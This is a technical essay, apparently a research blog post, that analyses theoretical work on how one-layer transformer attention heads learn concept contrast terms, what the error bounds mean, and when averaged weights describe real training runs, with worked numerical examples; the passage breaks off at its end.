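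- $\tau_r$ and $\rho_j$ are memorised noise. The $\tau$ terms belong to irrelevant concepts, and the $\rho$ terms make up the remainder.

The algebra alone would allow a term for every pair of directions, a million in the paper's simulation. Lemma 1 has only a thousand. To see where the others went, look at how one prompt changes the query matrix. The update is a weighted sum of terms of the form

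$$W_K\,(x_l - x_j)\,x_{\text{query}}^\top ,$$

where $x_l$ and $x_j$ are the words of two examples. If the two words are on opposite sides of the concept, their difference is $\pm 2b_k$, apart from noise and extra features. The shared part has cancelled, so it gets no push from training. The query itself is $a_k + b_k$ or $a_k - b_k$, depending on its side, so the update contains both $b_k a_k^\top$ and $b_k b_k^\top$. The sign of $b_k a_k^\top$ is opposite for positive and negative queries, which are equally common, and these terms cancel on average. The $b_k b_k^\top$ terms have the same sign for both and add up. Irrelevant concepts appear equally often with either label, so their contributions cancel as well.

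The term $b_k a_k^\top$ cancels exactly only if the hidden layer responds equally strongly to positive and negative prompts. The paper relies on the symmetry of the data for this, but a layer with random starting weights will respond only approximately equally. Small cross terms should therefore remain, and they would bias the head slightly toward one label whatever the query is.

### A worked example

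In the paper's simulation the feature vectors have length 10, and the two sides of a concept have a cosine of 0.5. Their dot product is therefore 50, which gives

$$\|a_k\|^2 = \tfrac14(100 + 100 + 2\cdot 50) = 75, \qquad \|b_k\|^2 = \tfrac14(100 + 100 - 2\cdot 50) = 25 .$$

With a starting scale of $\sigma_0 = 0.1$, the coefficients start at $\alpha_k = 0.1 \times 75 = 7.5$ and $\beta_k = 0.1 \times 25 = 2.5$. There are two relevant concepts, 100 irrelevant ones and 1,000 dimensions. In the last column below, $\beta_k$ rises to 10 to illustrate a trained model.

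| Direction | Number of terms | Starting coefficient | Same, for a direction of length 1 | Length-1 coefficient after raising $\beta_k$ to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part $a_k$ | 2 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Contrast part $b_k$ | 2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Irrelevant concept $\nu_r$ | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Orthogonal to all features $n_j$ | 896 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each of the paper's coefficients depends on the length of its direction, so comparing them across rows is misleading. At the start, irrelevant concepts have the largest coefficients, even though the matrix acts the same way on every direction.

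Ignoring noise and extra features, the attention score between the query and an example of the same concept is

$$s = \frac{\alpha_k^2}{\|a_k\|^2} \pm \frac{\beta_k^2}{\|b_k\|^2},$$

with a plus if they are on the same side and a minus if they are on opposite sides. The squares appear because the query and key matrices each contribute one factor. At the start,

$$s_{\text{same}} = \frac{56.25}{75} + \frac{6.25}{25} = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.0, \qquad s_{\text{opposite}} = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5 .$$

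With two examples of each kind, the correct ones get $e^{1.0}/(e^{1.0} + e^{0.5})$, or about 62% of the attention. Even the untrained head attends somewhat more to the correct examples, because an identity matrix gives higher scores to more similar vectors.

Raising $\beta_k$ to 10 changes the scores to $0.75 + 4 = 4.75$ and $0.75 - 4 = -3.25$. The correct examples now get more than 99.9% of the attention. The shared part adds 0.75 to both scores, so softmax cancels it, and the correct share is

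$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta_k^2/\|b_k\|^2}} .$$

The hidden layer receives the shared part of the label in full and the contrast part multiplied by $2p - 1$. At 62% attention, only about a quarter of the contrast gets through because the rest averages out, while at 99.9% nearly all of it gets through.

With $\beta_k$ at 10, the two contrast terms make up only about 3% of the squared norm of $W_Q$, and the remainder makes up 87%. In the query-key matrix, where the coefficients multiply, the contrast terms' share is about 34%. Someone who ranked the parts of $W_Q$ by total size would probably discard these two terms, which are the only ones that training built. They would be obvious in the difference between the trained and the initial matrix.

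The head can work even if the irrelevant terms remain. If the query and an example happen to share an irrelevant concept, which occurs in just under 1% of pairs in these settings, their score rises by 1.0. At the start of training, that is twice the gap between same-side and opposite-side examples. After training, the gap is 8, so the accidental match has little effect.

A match on the other relevant concept causes more trouble, because training has strengthened that concept's contrast term too. The match adds 4.75 if both words are on the same side of the concept. The head cannot detect which concept the prompt is about, which is one reason the proof needs $K$ to be large and such matches to be rare.

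### Why the contrast terms grow and the others don't

In the paper's derivation, the shared, irrelevant and remainder coefficients of the attention matrices all follow the rule $\alpha^{(t+1)} = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,\alpha^{(t)}$. The penalty shrinks them, and nothing increases them. With the stated step sizes, they fall roughly as $(\gamma/(\gamma + t))^2$. In the simulation, where $\gamma = 10{,}000$, they fall by 2% over 100 steps, and halving them would take more than 4,000 steps.

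In these matrices, $\tau$ and $\rho$ reflect only what is left of the initial identity matrix, not any training example, so "memorised noise" is a poor name for them. A single run trains on particular batches with particular noise, so its weights can contain traces of individual examples, but these traces average out in the expected weights.

The contrast coefficients have an extra term. Up to a positive constant $C$, the rule is

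$$\beta^{(t+1)} = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,\beta^{(t)} + C\,\eta_t\,\beta^{(t)}\,h_t\,p_t(1 - p_t) ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of attention on the correct examples. The factor $h_t$ measures how well the hidden layer turns the label contrast into the right answer, weighted by how wrong the model still is.

The growth of $\beta$ is proportional to $\beta$ itself, so a coefficient that starts at exactly zero stays there. The identity initialisation avoids this by giving every concept a nonzero coefficient. The factor $h_t$ can be negative at first, if the random hidden layer responds to the labels with the wrong sign, and then attention to the correct examples falls for a while. But these examples still have more than half of the attention, so the hidden layer learns the right sign, $h_t$ turns positive and $\beta$ starts to grow. The factor $p_t(1 - p_t)$ is 0.235 at the start of the worked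 example and about 700 times smaller at the end, so growth slows until the penalty balances it.

Lemma 4 gives the result at the end of the training period that the paper considers:

$$\alpha_k = O(\alpha_k^{(0)}), \qquad \beta_k = \Theta\!\left(\|\mu\|\sqrt{\log\!\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\lambda K_1}\log\frac{\|q\|^2}{m\lambda K_1}\Big)}\right)$$

Here $K_1$ is the number of relevant concepts, and $\|\mu\|$ and $\|q\|$ are the lengths of the word and label features. The first statement means the shared coefficient is at most of the order of its starting value. The second gives the contrast coefficient's size up to unspecified constants. With the simulation's settings and all such constants set to 1, it is about 35. Treated the same way, a formula in the paper's appendix for the final attention share gives a coefficient of about 12. The 10 in the worked example is therefore a reasonable size,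 but Lemma 4 doesn't determine the number. Making the penalty $\lambda$ ten times smaller raises the estimate by only about 10%.

### The bound on test error

Theorem 2 concerns the share of new prompts that the trained model gets wrong. Under the paper's conditions and with high probability, after a certain initial number of steps the error obeys

$$\text{error after } T \text{ steps} \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{C\,\Delta^2\, m\,\lambda^2\,(\gamma + T)}{K_1\|q\|^2\big((L-1)\|\mu\|^2 + 1\big)}\right),$$

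where $L$ is the number of examples in a prompt, $C$ is again an unspecified constant and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. The proof first shows that a model with the expected weights makes no errors. It then shows that any model whose weights lie within a distance $\Delta$ of them makes none either. Errors can come only from runs that end up further away, and the proof bounds their probability (whether real runs stay that close to the mean is a separate question).

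Each further tenfold reduction in error takes the same number of extra steps. Bu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of a similar transformer, in which a tenfold reduction required a hundred times as many examples. They call the comparison informal because the models differ.

The theorem is more useful for describing the shape of this curve than for predicting training time. With the simulation's settings and an allowed failure probability of 1%, the paper's formula for $\Delta$ gives a value less than $10^{-15}$. If $C$ is around 1, the bound then needs more than $10^{38}$ steps to guarantee anything useful, while the simulation ran for 100 steps.

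Theorem 2's claim of "no errors" can hold only for prompts with at least one example on the query's side. If each example's side is drawn independently, one in sixteen prompts with four examples has none on that side. The query affects the output only through the model's attention to the examples, so the model can't get all such prompts right, however well it is trained. The paper states that a matching example is needed in its result on new kinds of prompts, but not in the theorem.

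### New combinations of known concepts

Proposition 1 extends the guarantee to test prompts from a different distribution. Three things may change:

- The prompt can have any number of examples.
- Concepts can occur with any frequencies, and several can be shared within a prompt. There must still be at least one shared concept and one example with the query's label, and words must be equally likely to fall on either side.
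- The feature vectors can be new. A new shared part can be any combination of the old shared parts with non-negative weights, and a new contrast part any such combination of the old contrast parts. The same holds for labels. Irrelevant concepts can be replaced by any vectors of similar length outside the space of the old features.

The trained matrices show why this works. Suppose a new word has the vector $a_1 + b_2$, which combines the shared part of concept 1 with the contrast part of concept 2. This vector was not the feature of any single concept in training. The score between two such words is still 4.75, and the score with $a_1 - b_2$ is still −3.25, because the head has strengthened both contrast directions equally.

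The non-negative weights matter mainly for the labels. The label contrast enters the hidden layer only once, so reversing its sign reverses the answer. Reversing a contrast direction in the attention score changes nothing, because the direction enters through both the query and the key and the two sign changes cancel.

By the same calculation, training does not help the head with a contrast direction that is orthogonal to all the trained ones and has the same length. The head has only its initial coefficient for that direction, so the gap in scores is still 0.5 and correct examples get 62% of the attention. The model has learned only to recombine the distinctions it trained on. Bu and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain how language models solve unfamiliar tasks, but it could at most explain the cases in which the new task is a mixture of old ones.

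As printed, Proposition 1 doesn't cover the original words. It requires the new contrast part of a word to be at least as long as the new shared part, but in the training data the shared part $a_k$ is always longer than the contrast part $b_k$, because the dot product between the two sides is positive.

### The simulations

The simulation uses the sizes from the worked example, with four examples in each prompt and 50 neurons in the hidden layer. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per dimension, so a noise vector has length about 0.3, compared with 10 for a feature. Training lasts 100 steps of 16 prompts each, with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.002$, and the test set has 5,000 prompts.

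The paper tracks the loss, the attention on correct examples and the largest coefficient products of each kind. It reports that the error falls quickly and that the coefficients develop as Lemma 4 describes. It then tests the same trained model on prompts with two or five examples, on a mixture with 80% of one concept and 20% of the other, and on words with swapped contrast parts, $a_1 \pm b_2$ and $a_2 \pm b_1$. The model handles all these changes, even though the swapped words violate the printed condition of Proposition 1, with a contrast part of length 5 and a shared part of length 8.7.

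The simulations also fall outside the conditions of the theorems. These conditions contain a constant that has to be "sufficiently large". Even if it is only 1, and the allowed probability of failure is 1%, three settings are too big:

| Setting | Value in the simulation | Largest value allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise per dimension | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Starting scale of query and key matrices | 0.1 | 0.034 |
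| Starting scale of the hidden layer | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

Reducing the noise wouldn't be enough, because another condition requires more feature vectors when there is less noise. With the other settings unchanged, the simulations would need at least 3,200 feature vectors instead of 104. They are therefore evidence that the same behaviour occurs in a wider range of settings than the proof covers, rather than a test of the theorems as stated. This is encouraging, although the simulations still use the artificial data and model.

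### Which assumptions do the work

The paper proves its results for training with softmax attention, a non-linear hidden layer and cross-entropy loss, all of which real models use and many earlier analyses left out. The results hold for any batch size and number of examples. But the simple form of Lemma 1 depends heavily on choices that don't match real models.

The most important assumption is that the concept directions are known and orthogonal, which rules out superposition. If the directions overlapped, strengthening one contrast term would also change the scores for other concepts.

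The identity initialisation gives each contrast direction the same positive starting coefficient in the query and key matrices. Language models normally start from separate random matrices, so a concept's query and key coefficients could have opposite signs. The head would then start out attending more to the wrong examples.

The frozen value matrix and the zero blocks ensure that the head's attention scores depend on words and its output carries label information. In a model that trains all its matrices, label information could also enter the scores, and the values could carry information about words. The input format also helps by putting each word and its label in one column. In ordinary text they are separate tokens, so an earlier layer would have to combine them before a head could do this kind of matching.

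Low noise keeps the random part of a word from steering the updates. The paper describes low noise as a reasonable assumption for language, though less so for images. The proof also simplifies by computing each average update at the mean weights. The true mean update is an average over all the weights that training might have reached by then, and in a non-linear model it generally differs from the average update computed at the mean weights. Strictly, Lemma 1 therefore describes an idealised path that follows the average update at every step.

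Finally, the model has one layer and one head. The paper lists additional attention layers as a refinement that would bring the analysis closer to practice. With several layers, the vectors that reach a head would change during training, so the directions $a_k$ and $b_k$ would no longer be fixed in advance. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of theory to the recall of facts.

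## When an average of weights describes an actual model

Lemma 1 gives expected weights, but each training run produces one particular set. The average over many runs can be close to the weights from each run, or it can describe a model that no run produces, depending mainly on what differs between the averaged matrices.

### Four kinds of average

The average in Lemma 1 is over batch order, across runs that start from the same weights but see different random batches. If the starting weights influence the result more than the random batches do, the runs end up close together, and their mean is a less noisy version of each.

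The average of a query matrix over random initialisations, by contrast, is usually zero, however much each run has learned.

Researchers can also average over checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during a single run. This smooths out recent fluctuations as long as the weights have not moved far. In the worked example above, the contrast coefficient rose from 2.5 to 10, and the attention on correct examples rose from 62% to more than 99.9%. The mean coefficient, 6.25, gives 96%, which matches the model somewhere in the middle of training rather than at the start or the end, and is higher than the average attention of 81%. If a model learns several things at different times, the averaged weights may not match the model at any point in the run.

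Averaging the query-key matrices of a layer's heads gives their mean attention score exactly, because scores are linear in the matrix, but it doesn't give their mean attention pattern. Suppose one head scores the first of two tokens 6 points higher than the second, and another head scores them equally. The heads give the first token 99.8% and 50% of their attention, or 75% on average. The averaged matrix scores the first token 3 points higher, which gives it 95% of the attention.

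The average over heads also depends on how a layer's computation is divided among its heads. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, point out that one head can be replaced by two with the same query-key matrix, producing, say, 30% and 70% of the original output, without changing what the layer computes. That query-key matrix then counts twice in the average. An average over heads, such as the one for Pythia models discussed later, therefore summarizes a layer rather than describing any head in it.

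### Why the expected query matrix is zero

Reversing the signs of both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ leaves the query-key matrix $W_K^\top W_Q$ unchanged, so the loss $L$ on any batch is unchanged too:

$$L(-W_Q, -W_K) = L(W_Q, W_K)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $W_Q$ shows that the gradients at the two points are opposite:

$$\nabla_Q L\,(-W_Q, -W_K) = -\nabla_Q L\,(W_Q, W_K)$$

The same holds for $W_K$. Now take two runs that see the same batches, one starting from $(W_Q, W_K)$ and the other from $(-W_Q, -W_K)$, with all other weights equal. Every update in the second run is the negative of the update in the first, so the two runs remain mirror images throughout training. A penalty on the size of the weights doesn't break the symmetry. Nor does the common optimiser Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient by its recent size, whatever its sign. (Query and key biases have to change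 sign as well, which is no obstacle if they start at zero.)

A Gaussian initialisation with mean zero makes both starting points equally likely. At every step $t$, then,

$$\mathbb{E}[W_Q^{(t)}] = -\mathbb{E}[W_Q^{(t)}] = 0 .$$

Averaging weights across training runs can hide what every run learned, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the query and key matrices be single numbers $q$ and $k$, and let training minimise $\tfrac12(qk - 4)^2$ from a small random start. Runs in which $q + k$ starts out positive end near $(2, 2)$, and the others end near $(-2, -2)$. Both solutions have the product 4, which minimises the loss. But $q$ and $k$ each average 0 across runs, so someone who multiplied these averages would get 0 and wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing.

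In general, the mean of a product differs from the product of the means by a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}[W_K^\top W_Q] = \mathbb{E}[W_K]^\top\,\mathbb{E}[W_Q] + \mathbb{E}\big[(W_K - \mathbb{E}W_K)^\top (W_Q - \mathbb{E}W_Q)\big]$$

In the example, the equation is 4 = 0 + 4, so everything the runs learned is in the covariance, which measures how the two matrices vary together. If all runs stay close to their mean, the covariance is small and the product of the means is a good approximation. Bu and colleagues compute their expected attention scores from the product of the means, so their scores describe a real run only if its weights stay close to the mean.

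### Rotations, reordered heads and changed coordinates

For single numbers, it works to choose a sign for each run before averaging, so that every run in the example ends near $(2, 2)$. But a head with several internal dimensions also allows rotations of both factors, which are among the invertible changes that leave its query-key matrix unchanged. A Gaussian initialisation with independent entries of equal variance has no preferred rotation, and neither does plain gradient descent.

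A head with two internal dimensions and $W_Q = W_K = 2I$ has the query-key matrix $4I$. Rotating both factors by the same angle $\theta$ gives a copy with the same query-key matrix. Averaging the factors of the two copies and then multiplying gives $4\cos^2(\theta/2)\,I$, which is $2I$ at 90 degrees and zero at 180 degrees. The averaged head is therefore weaker than either copy, although the copies do the same thing. With rotary position encoding, generally only rotations within each pair of dimensions leave the head's behavior unchanged, but these still include reversing all signs.

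Averaging query-key matrices instead of their factors solves the problem within a head, but the order of the heads is still arbitrary. Suppose that in one run the first head contains the term 4 · [italian][italian]$^\top$ and the second contains 4 · [food][food]$^\top$, and that these are swapped in another run. Averaging head by head gives two identical heads, each with a coefficient of 2 for both concepts, so neither specialises. A match multiplies the odds of attention by $e^4$, or about 55, in the original heads, but only by $e^2$, or about 7.4, in the averaged ones.

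Even with a single head, there is the residual stream to consider. Like a rotation of the whole stream, reversing one of its coordinates or swapping two throughout the model doesn't change what the model computes. This is exact for models with RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size without subtracting the average first. If all the weights, including the token vectors, start out random and symmetric, the argument about signs applies again. Reversing coordinate $a$ changes the sign of every off-diagonal entry in row and column $a$ of the query-key matrix, so these entries average to zero. Swapping coordinates shows that the diagonal entries have equal means. What is left is

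$$\mathbb{E}[W_K^\top W_Q] = c\,I$$

for some number $c$. The expected query-key matrix therefore treats all directions alike, even if every run has learned strong and specific concept terms. Bu and colleagues avoid this because their word vectors are fixed and the same in every run.

Quantities that none of these changes affect are safe to average over random initialisations:

| Quantity | Signs or rotation inside a head | Order of heads | Coordinates of the residual stream |
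|---|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | changes | changes | changes |
| Query-key matrix of a numbered head | same | changes | changes |
| Singular values of that matrix | same | changes | same |
| Its coefficient for two concepts, with directions found in the same model | same | changes | same |
| Largest such coefficient in the layer | same | same | same |
| Loss on a given text | same | same | same |

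Concept terms can be averaged across models by finding the directions separately in each model, computing the coefficients there, and averaging only the coefficients. For example, [italian] can be defined in every model by the same operation on that model's own token vectors. Heads still have to be matched across models or summarized, for instance by the largest coefficient in the layer. That summary has its own chance level, because the maximum of a set of random numbers is also large.

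### Averaging transformers trained from different seeds

Another option is to undo the symmetries first, by rewriting one model in the coordinates of the other. Researchers test this by moving in a straight line from the weights $\theta_A$ of one model to the weights $\theta_B$ of another. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along the way exceeds a straight line between the two end losses:

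$$\max_{0\le s\le 1}\; L\big(s\theta_A + (1-s)\theta_B\big) - s\,L(\theta_A) - (1-s)\,L(\theta_B)$$

A barrier of zero means that every weighted average of the two models performs about as well as the models themselves. This property is called *linear mode connectivity*. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), it typically fails for raw weights but often appears once researchers account for symmetries.

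Theus and colleagues tested it on small transformers with six layers and eight heads per layer. They trained image classifiers from four seeds on each of the datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, and two language models of the GPT-2 type on the text collection BookCorpus. They then compared plain averaging with several ways of aligning the models:

| Method | Images, 10 classes | Images, 100 classes | Language |
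|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned alignment, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned alignment, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the language models, a barrier of 4.35 means that the worst mixture typically gives the correct next token a probability about 77 times lower than expected from the end models. The best alignment reduces this factor to 1.5. Plain averaging therefore fails for separately trained transformers, even when they have the same architecture and training data.

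Weight matching uses no data. It pairs up heads whose query-key and value-output products are most similar, reorders the neurons in the other layers, and finds one rotation for the whole residual stream. This rotation was largely arbitrary, with its angles spread about evenly around the circle. This fits the argument above that separate runs store similar things in unrelated coordinates.

The learned alignment starts from weight matching and then trains the reorderings and the rotation to reduce the loss of the mixtures. Training hardly changed which heads and neurons were paired, so nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation. Starting from weight matching was necessary, because without it the barriers were still positive after 15 passes through the data.

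These results show that some pairs of models have a usable average. They are weaker evidence that independent runs learn the same matrices, because the learned rotation has over 130,000 free parameters in the language model, and training optimizes them specifically to make the mixtures work. The alignment is legitimate because it doesn't change what either model computes, but a low barrier doesn't show how similar the individual concept terms are. The barriers from weight matching measure similarity in the weights more fairly, and they are well above zero.

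Computing an expected matrix also requires putting many runs in a common set of coordinates, and Theus and colleagues aligned only pairs. They cite an argument by Ito, Yamada and Kumagai that weight matching carries over more consistently from pair to pair than learned alignment, which may overfit to a particular pair. Theus and colleagues also used small language models, and list larger, more current ones as future work.

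### From the mean to a single run

Bu and colleagues need no alignment, because the identity initialisation selects one of the mirror-image solutions in advance and their model has only one head. The hidden layer starts with random weights, but they take the expectation only over batches, so each neuron keeps its own starting values. Averaging over the starting values as well would make all neurons with the same output sign identical.

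Starting every run from the same point does not quite guarantee that the average describes an actual model. If $q$ and $k$ both start at 0.001 in the one-dimensional example, an unlucky batch could push a run to the negative solution, and the average would again mix the positive and negative solutions. The contrast coefficients of Bu and colleagues face a similar risk early in training, when the hidden layer may still have the wrong sign and the coefficients shrink. The paper derives a lower bound on the coefficients during this period. With the simulation's settings, the bound is about 2.3, compared with a starting value of 2.5, so the expected path stays well away from zero.

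The next step is to show that individual runs stay near the mean. Imagine revealing the batches one at a time and predicting the final weights after each. Before any batch, the best prediction is the expected weights. After the last batch, it is the actual weights. Let $D_t$ be the change in the prediction when batch $t$ becomes known. These changes add up to the full distance between the run and the mean:

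$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} D_t = W^{(T+1)} - \mathbb{E}[W^{(T+1)}]$$

Given everything revealed so far, each change is zero on average, since otherwise the previous prediction would not have been the best one. A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and such sums rarely get far from zero. Lemma 5 of the paper, which Bu and colleagues take from earlier work, makes this precise. If the squares of the largest possible changes add up to at most $c_T^2$, then

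$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\text{the sum ever reaches size } \epsilon\Big] \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2c_T^2}\right).$$

At a distance of $3c_T$ the bound is 2.2%, and at $6c_T$ it is about 3 in 100 million.

The remaining step is to show that $c_T$ shrinks as training goes on. The paper bounds $D_t$ by how much the final weights can change when one batch is replaced with an independent one. This change should be small. If the final weight were just the average of $T$ noisy measurements, replacing one would move it by about $1/T$, and the sum of the $T$ squared changes would be about $1/T$. Decreasing step sizes and the penalty on large weights have a similar effect. However, while a contrast coefficient grows in proportion to its own size, any difference between two runs grows with it, so the early phase of training is when runs can diverge.

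Proposition 2 then links distance to behaviour, and it is the source of the safety margin $\Delta$ in the bound on test error. The margin applies to the combined distance of the three trained matrices from their means. (The paper writes $\nu$ for it.) It is the smaller of two quantities, and its size depends heavily on the starting scales:

- With the simulation's settings, $\Delta$ has the tiny value given earlier, below $10^{-15}$. The expected query matrix has a norm of about 3, so a run would have to match the mean about as closely as standard double-precision arithmetic can represent it.
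- With the largest starting scales that the conditions of the theorem allow, $\Delta$ is about 0.0001.

No real run would meet the first requirement. But Proposition 2 gives a sufficient condition, so models much further from the mean may also make no errors. The value of $\Delta$ is tiny largely because the estimate is rough and includes an exponential factor from a looser lower bound on the contrast coefficients. If the tighter bound could replace it, $\Delta$ would be about 0.02.

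For comparison, the simulation trains on 1,600 prompts. Each of the two concepts gets 800 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, which alone makes the amount of training per concept vary by about 2.5% from run to run. Runs that vary this much can easily resemble the mean in every way that matters and still fall outside the proven distance.

### The gradient at the mean weights

The martingale bound limits the distance to the true mean of the runs. Lemma 1 describes an idealised path that follows the gradient at the mean weights. This path can differ from the true mean when the loss is nonlinear.

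The one-dimensional example shows how large the gap can be. With $q = k = w$, each update is proportional to $4w - w^3$. If $w$ has mean $m$ and is spread symmetrically around it with standard deviation $s$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[4w - w^3] = 4m - m^3 - 3ms^2 .$$

Using the mean weight alone omits the last term. At $m = 1$ the simplified update is 3. The true average is 2.97 for a spread of 0.1, an error of 1%, but only 2.25 for a spread of 0.5. The error grows with the square of the spread, so following the gradient at the mean is reasonable only for runs that stay close together.

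In the appendix, Bu and colleagues prove the decomposition by induction over training steps. They assume it holds for the mean weights at one step, treat these weights as fixed matrices, and average the next gradient over a fresh batch. They also treat the average prompt as free of noise and perfectly balanced between categories. The symmetry of the data then gives the same form at the next step. The proof does not bound the error from replacing the average gradient over runs with the gradient at the mean weights.

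Lemma 2 gives a condition for the mean model to make no errors, and its proof makes a similar substitution. It replaces the mean model's output with the mean output over runs, although softmax and the hidden layer are nonlinear. For a neuron that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, the two can differ considerably. If the input is 1 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half, the output at the mean input is 0, but the mean output is 0.5.

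Small steps and low noise both reduce the spread between runs, which is a general reason to expect small errors. The argument also requires a bound on how these errors accumulate over thousands of steps, especially while the contrast coefficients are growing and magnifying any deviation.

For a model this small, an experiment could answer the question for particular settings. One would train the model a few dozen times from the same starting weights with different batches, average the resulting query matrices, and compare that average with the query matrix from a run that follows the average gradient at every step. The spread between the runs would also show how well the mean represents any one of them.

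## How training data decide which terms grow

Each training step adds a sum of outer products to a weight matrix. Suppose the matrix $W$ reads a vector $x$, and the loss would fall fastest if the output moved in the direction $e$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ then adds $\eta\, e x^\top$, averaged over the training data. For two directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1, the coefficient of the term $vu^\top$ changes by

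$$\Delta\,(v^\top W u) = \eta \cdot \text{average of } (v^\top e)(u^\top x) .$$

The term grows if adding more of $v$ to the matrix's output tends to lower the loss when its input contains $u$. So the concept terms that appear in a trained matrix depend on what occurs together in the data. Two recent papers study this process in detail, one with artificial data and random initial weights, the other with ordinary text.

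### Task directions and item directions

Bu and colleagues (2025) study how models recall facts when prompted with examples. Given "Japan Tokyo France Paris China", a model should continue with "Beijing". Earlier experiments by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that language models solve some of these tasks by adding vectors. Adding a vector for the task "find the capital" to the vector for "China" gives roughly the vector for "Beijing".

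The data in the paper follow this pattern. Each task $k$ has a high-level direction $a_k$ for the task itself, and a low-level direction $b_k$ that tells its items apart. All these directions have length 1 and are orthogonal. A task has only two items, so if they are Japan and France, the vectors are

$$\text{Japan} = 0.1a + b, \quad \text{Tokyo} = a + b, \quad \text{France} = 0.1a - b, \quad \text{Paris} = a - b ,$$

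plus noise and, now and then, the vectors of another task.

The model has a single attention head. It scales the head's output to length 1, adds it to the vector of the last word in the prompt, and picks the length-1 vocabulary vector that has the largest dot product with the sum. If the head outputs exactly $a$ and the last word is "Japan", the sum is $1.1a + b$. "Tokyo" then scores 1.48, while "Japan" and the task direction, "capital", score 1.10 each.

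The head therefore has to supply the part that both answers share. The residual stream carries the item from the last word. But in the 2024 model behind Lemma 1, the shared parts cancelled and only the contrast parts determined the answer. Whether a direction counts as signal depends on the task and the architecture, so labeling it "high-level" or "low-level" isn't enough to tell.

### Following coefficients from a random start

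The 2025 model starts with Gaussian query, key and value matrices instead of multiples of the identity. The expected query matrix is then zero, so Bu and colleagues instead track two numbers for each task within a single training run, and prove bounds that hold with high probability:

$$a_k^\top W_V\, a_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad (W_Q a_k)^\top (W_K a_k) .$$

These are the diagonal coefficients of the value matrix and the query-key matrix.

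The value coefficient starts out as a small random number and then grows in two phases. Its update contains a division by the length of the head's output before scaling. At first, the random starting weights make up most of that length, so the length is nearly constant and the coefficient grows linearly. Later the coefficient itself makes up most of it, and the rule becomes roughly

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{g}{c_t}$$

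for some constant $g$. The square of $c$ then grows linearly, so doubling the coefficient takes about four times as many steps in total.

The query-key coefficient can start out negative, which is the risk of random starts mentioned earlier. But a useful match changes the coefficient in proportion to

$$\|W_K a_k\|^2 + \|W_Q a_k\|^2 ,$$

which is always positive. In the paper's simulation, each of these squared lengths starts at about 0.003, while the coefficient starts at around 0.00005 in either direction. The wrong sign is therefore a small obstacle. This removes one of the worries about the identity initialisation in the 2024 paper, at least for this model.

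Without the small task component of the question's last word, the $0.1a$ in $0.1a + b$, the query would contain nothing that consistently matches the task token. A word contains $+b$ as often as $-b$, so terms linking the item direction to the task direction cancel on average.

### Training on questions or on examples

Bu and colleagues compare two kinds of training data. The first consists of single questions followed by their answers, such as "What is the capital of Japan" and "Tokyo". In the vector version, one token of the question is the task direction $a_k$, and the others are common words that occur equally often in all tasks. The second consists of word-label prompts such as "Japan Tokyo France Paris Japan", with "Tokyo" as the answer.

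The head can attend to every word except the last, so in a question it can read the task direction and the common words but never an item direction. A correct answer requires more of $a$ and either $+b$ or $-b$, depending on the item. Each update to the value matrix therefore contains $aa^\top$, which accumulates, and $ba^\top$ with a sign that varies by item, so it largely cancels. The term $bb^\top$ gets no update because the head never reads $b$.

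In a word-label prompt, the head does read $b$. If a prompt has more Japanese examples than French ones, their average contains some $+b$, and the update contains a positive amount of $bb^\top$ if the answer is also Japanese or a negative amount if it is French. The example items are independent of the answer item in this data, so the two cases should balance. They don't balance exactly in a finite training set, and gradient descent learns the accidental pattern.

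The paper proves that for some tasks, the coefficient of $bb^\top$ then grows to the same order of magnitude as that of $aa^\top$. (A later sentence in the paper calls these components negligible, but this contradicts the equation just before it and seems to be a mistake.) Longer training doesn't help, because the head's output is scaled to length 1, so only the ratio of the two components matters.

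Suppose the head has learned some of this term and, on a prompt with mostly Japanese examples, outputs $0.75a + 0.66b$. If the last word is "Japan", the model still answers "Tokyo", which scores 1.78 against 1.74 for "Japan". If the last word is "France", the sum is $0.85a - 0.34b$, and the model gets it wrong because "capital" scores 0.85 and "Paris" only 0.84.

The simulation uses two tasks, 3,000 dimensions and 200 training examples:

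| Training data | Length of training | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with answers | 2,000 passes | falls quickly to zero |
| Word-label prompts | 5,000 passes | stays at about 0.2 |
| Prompts made of several questions with answers | 5,000 passes | stays at about 0.2 |

The third row shows that the question format alone doesn't prevent the harmful terms from growing. When earlier answers are in the prompt, the head can read their item directions again, and the same terms grow.

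### Harmful terms along meaningful directions

In this model, concept terms cause the errors. Decomposing the value matrix along the true directions would give $bb^\top$ a large coefficient, and the term has a clear interpretation because it copies the difference between Japan and France. Keeping the concept terms and discarding the remainder as noise would therefore preserve the errors.

Bu and colleagues contrast this with earlier theoretical work on image classifiers, in which a model overfits by storing the random noise in its training images. Here the noise was also sizeable. With a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 3,000 dimensions, a noise vector has a length of about 0.55, compared with 1 for a feature. The model still went wrong along a feature direction, so a test for memorised training examples that looks only at the remainder would miss the problem.

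I would be careful about two parts of the result, though.

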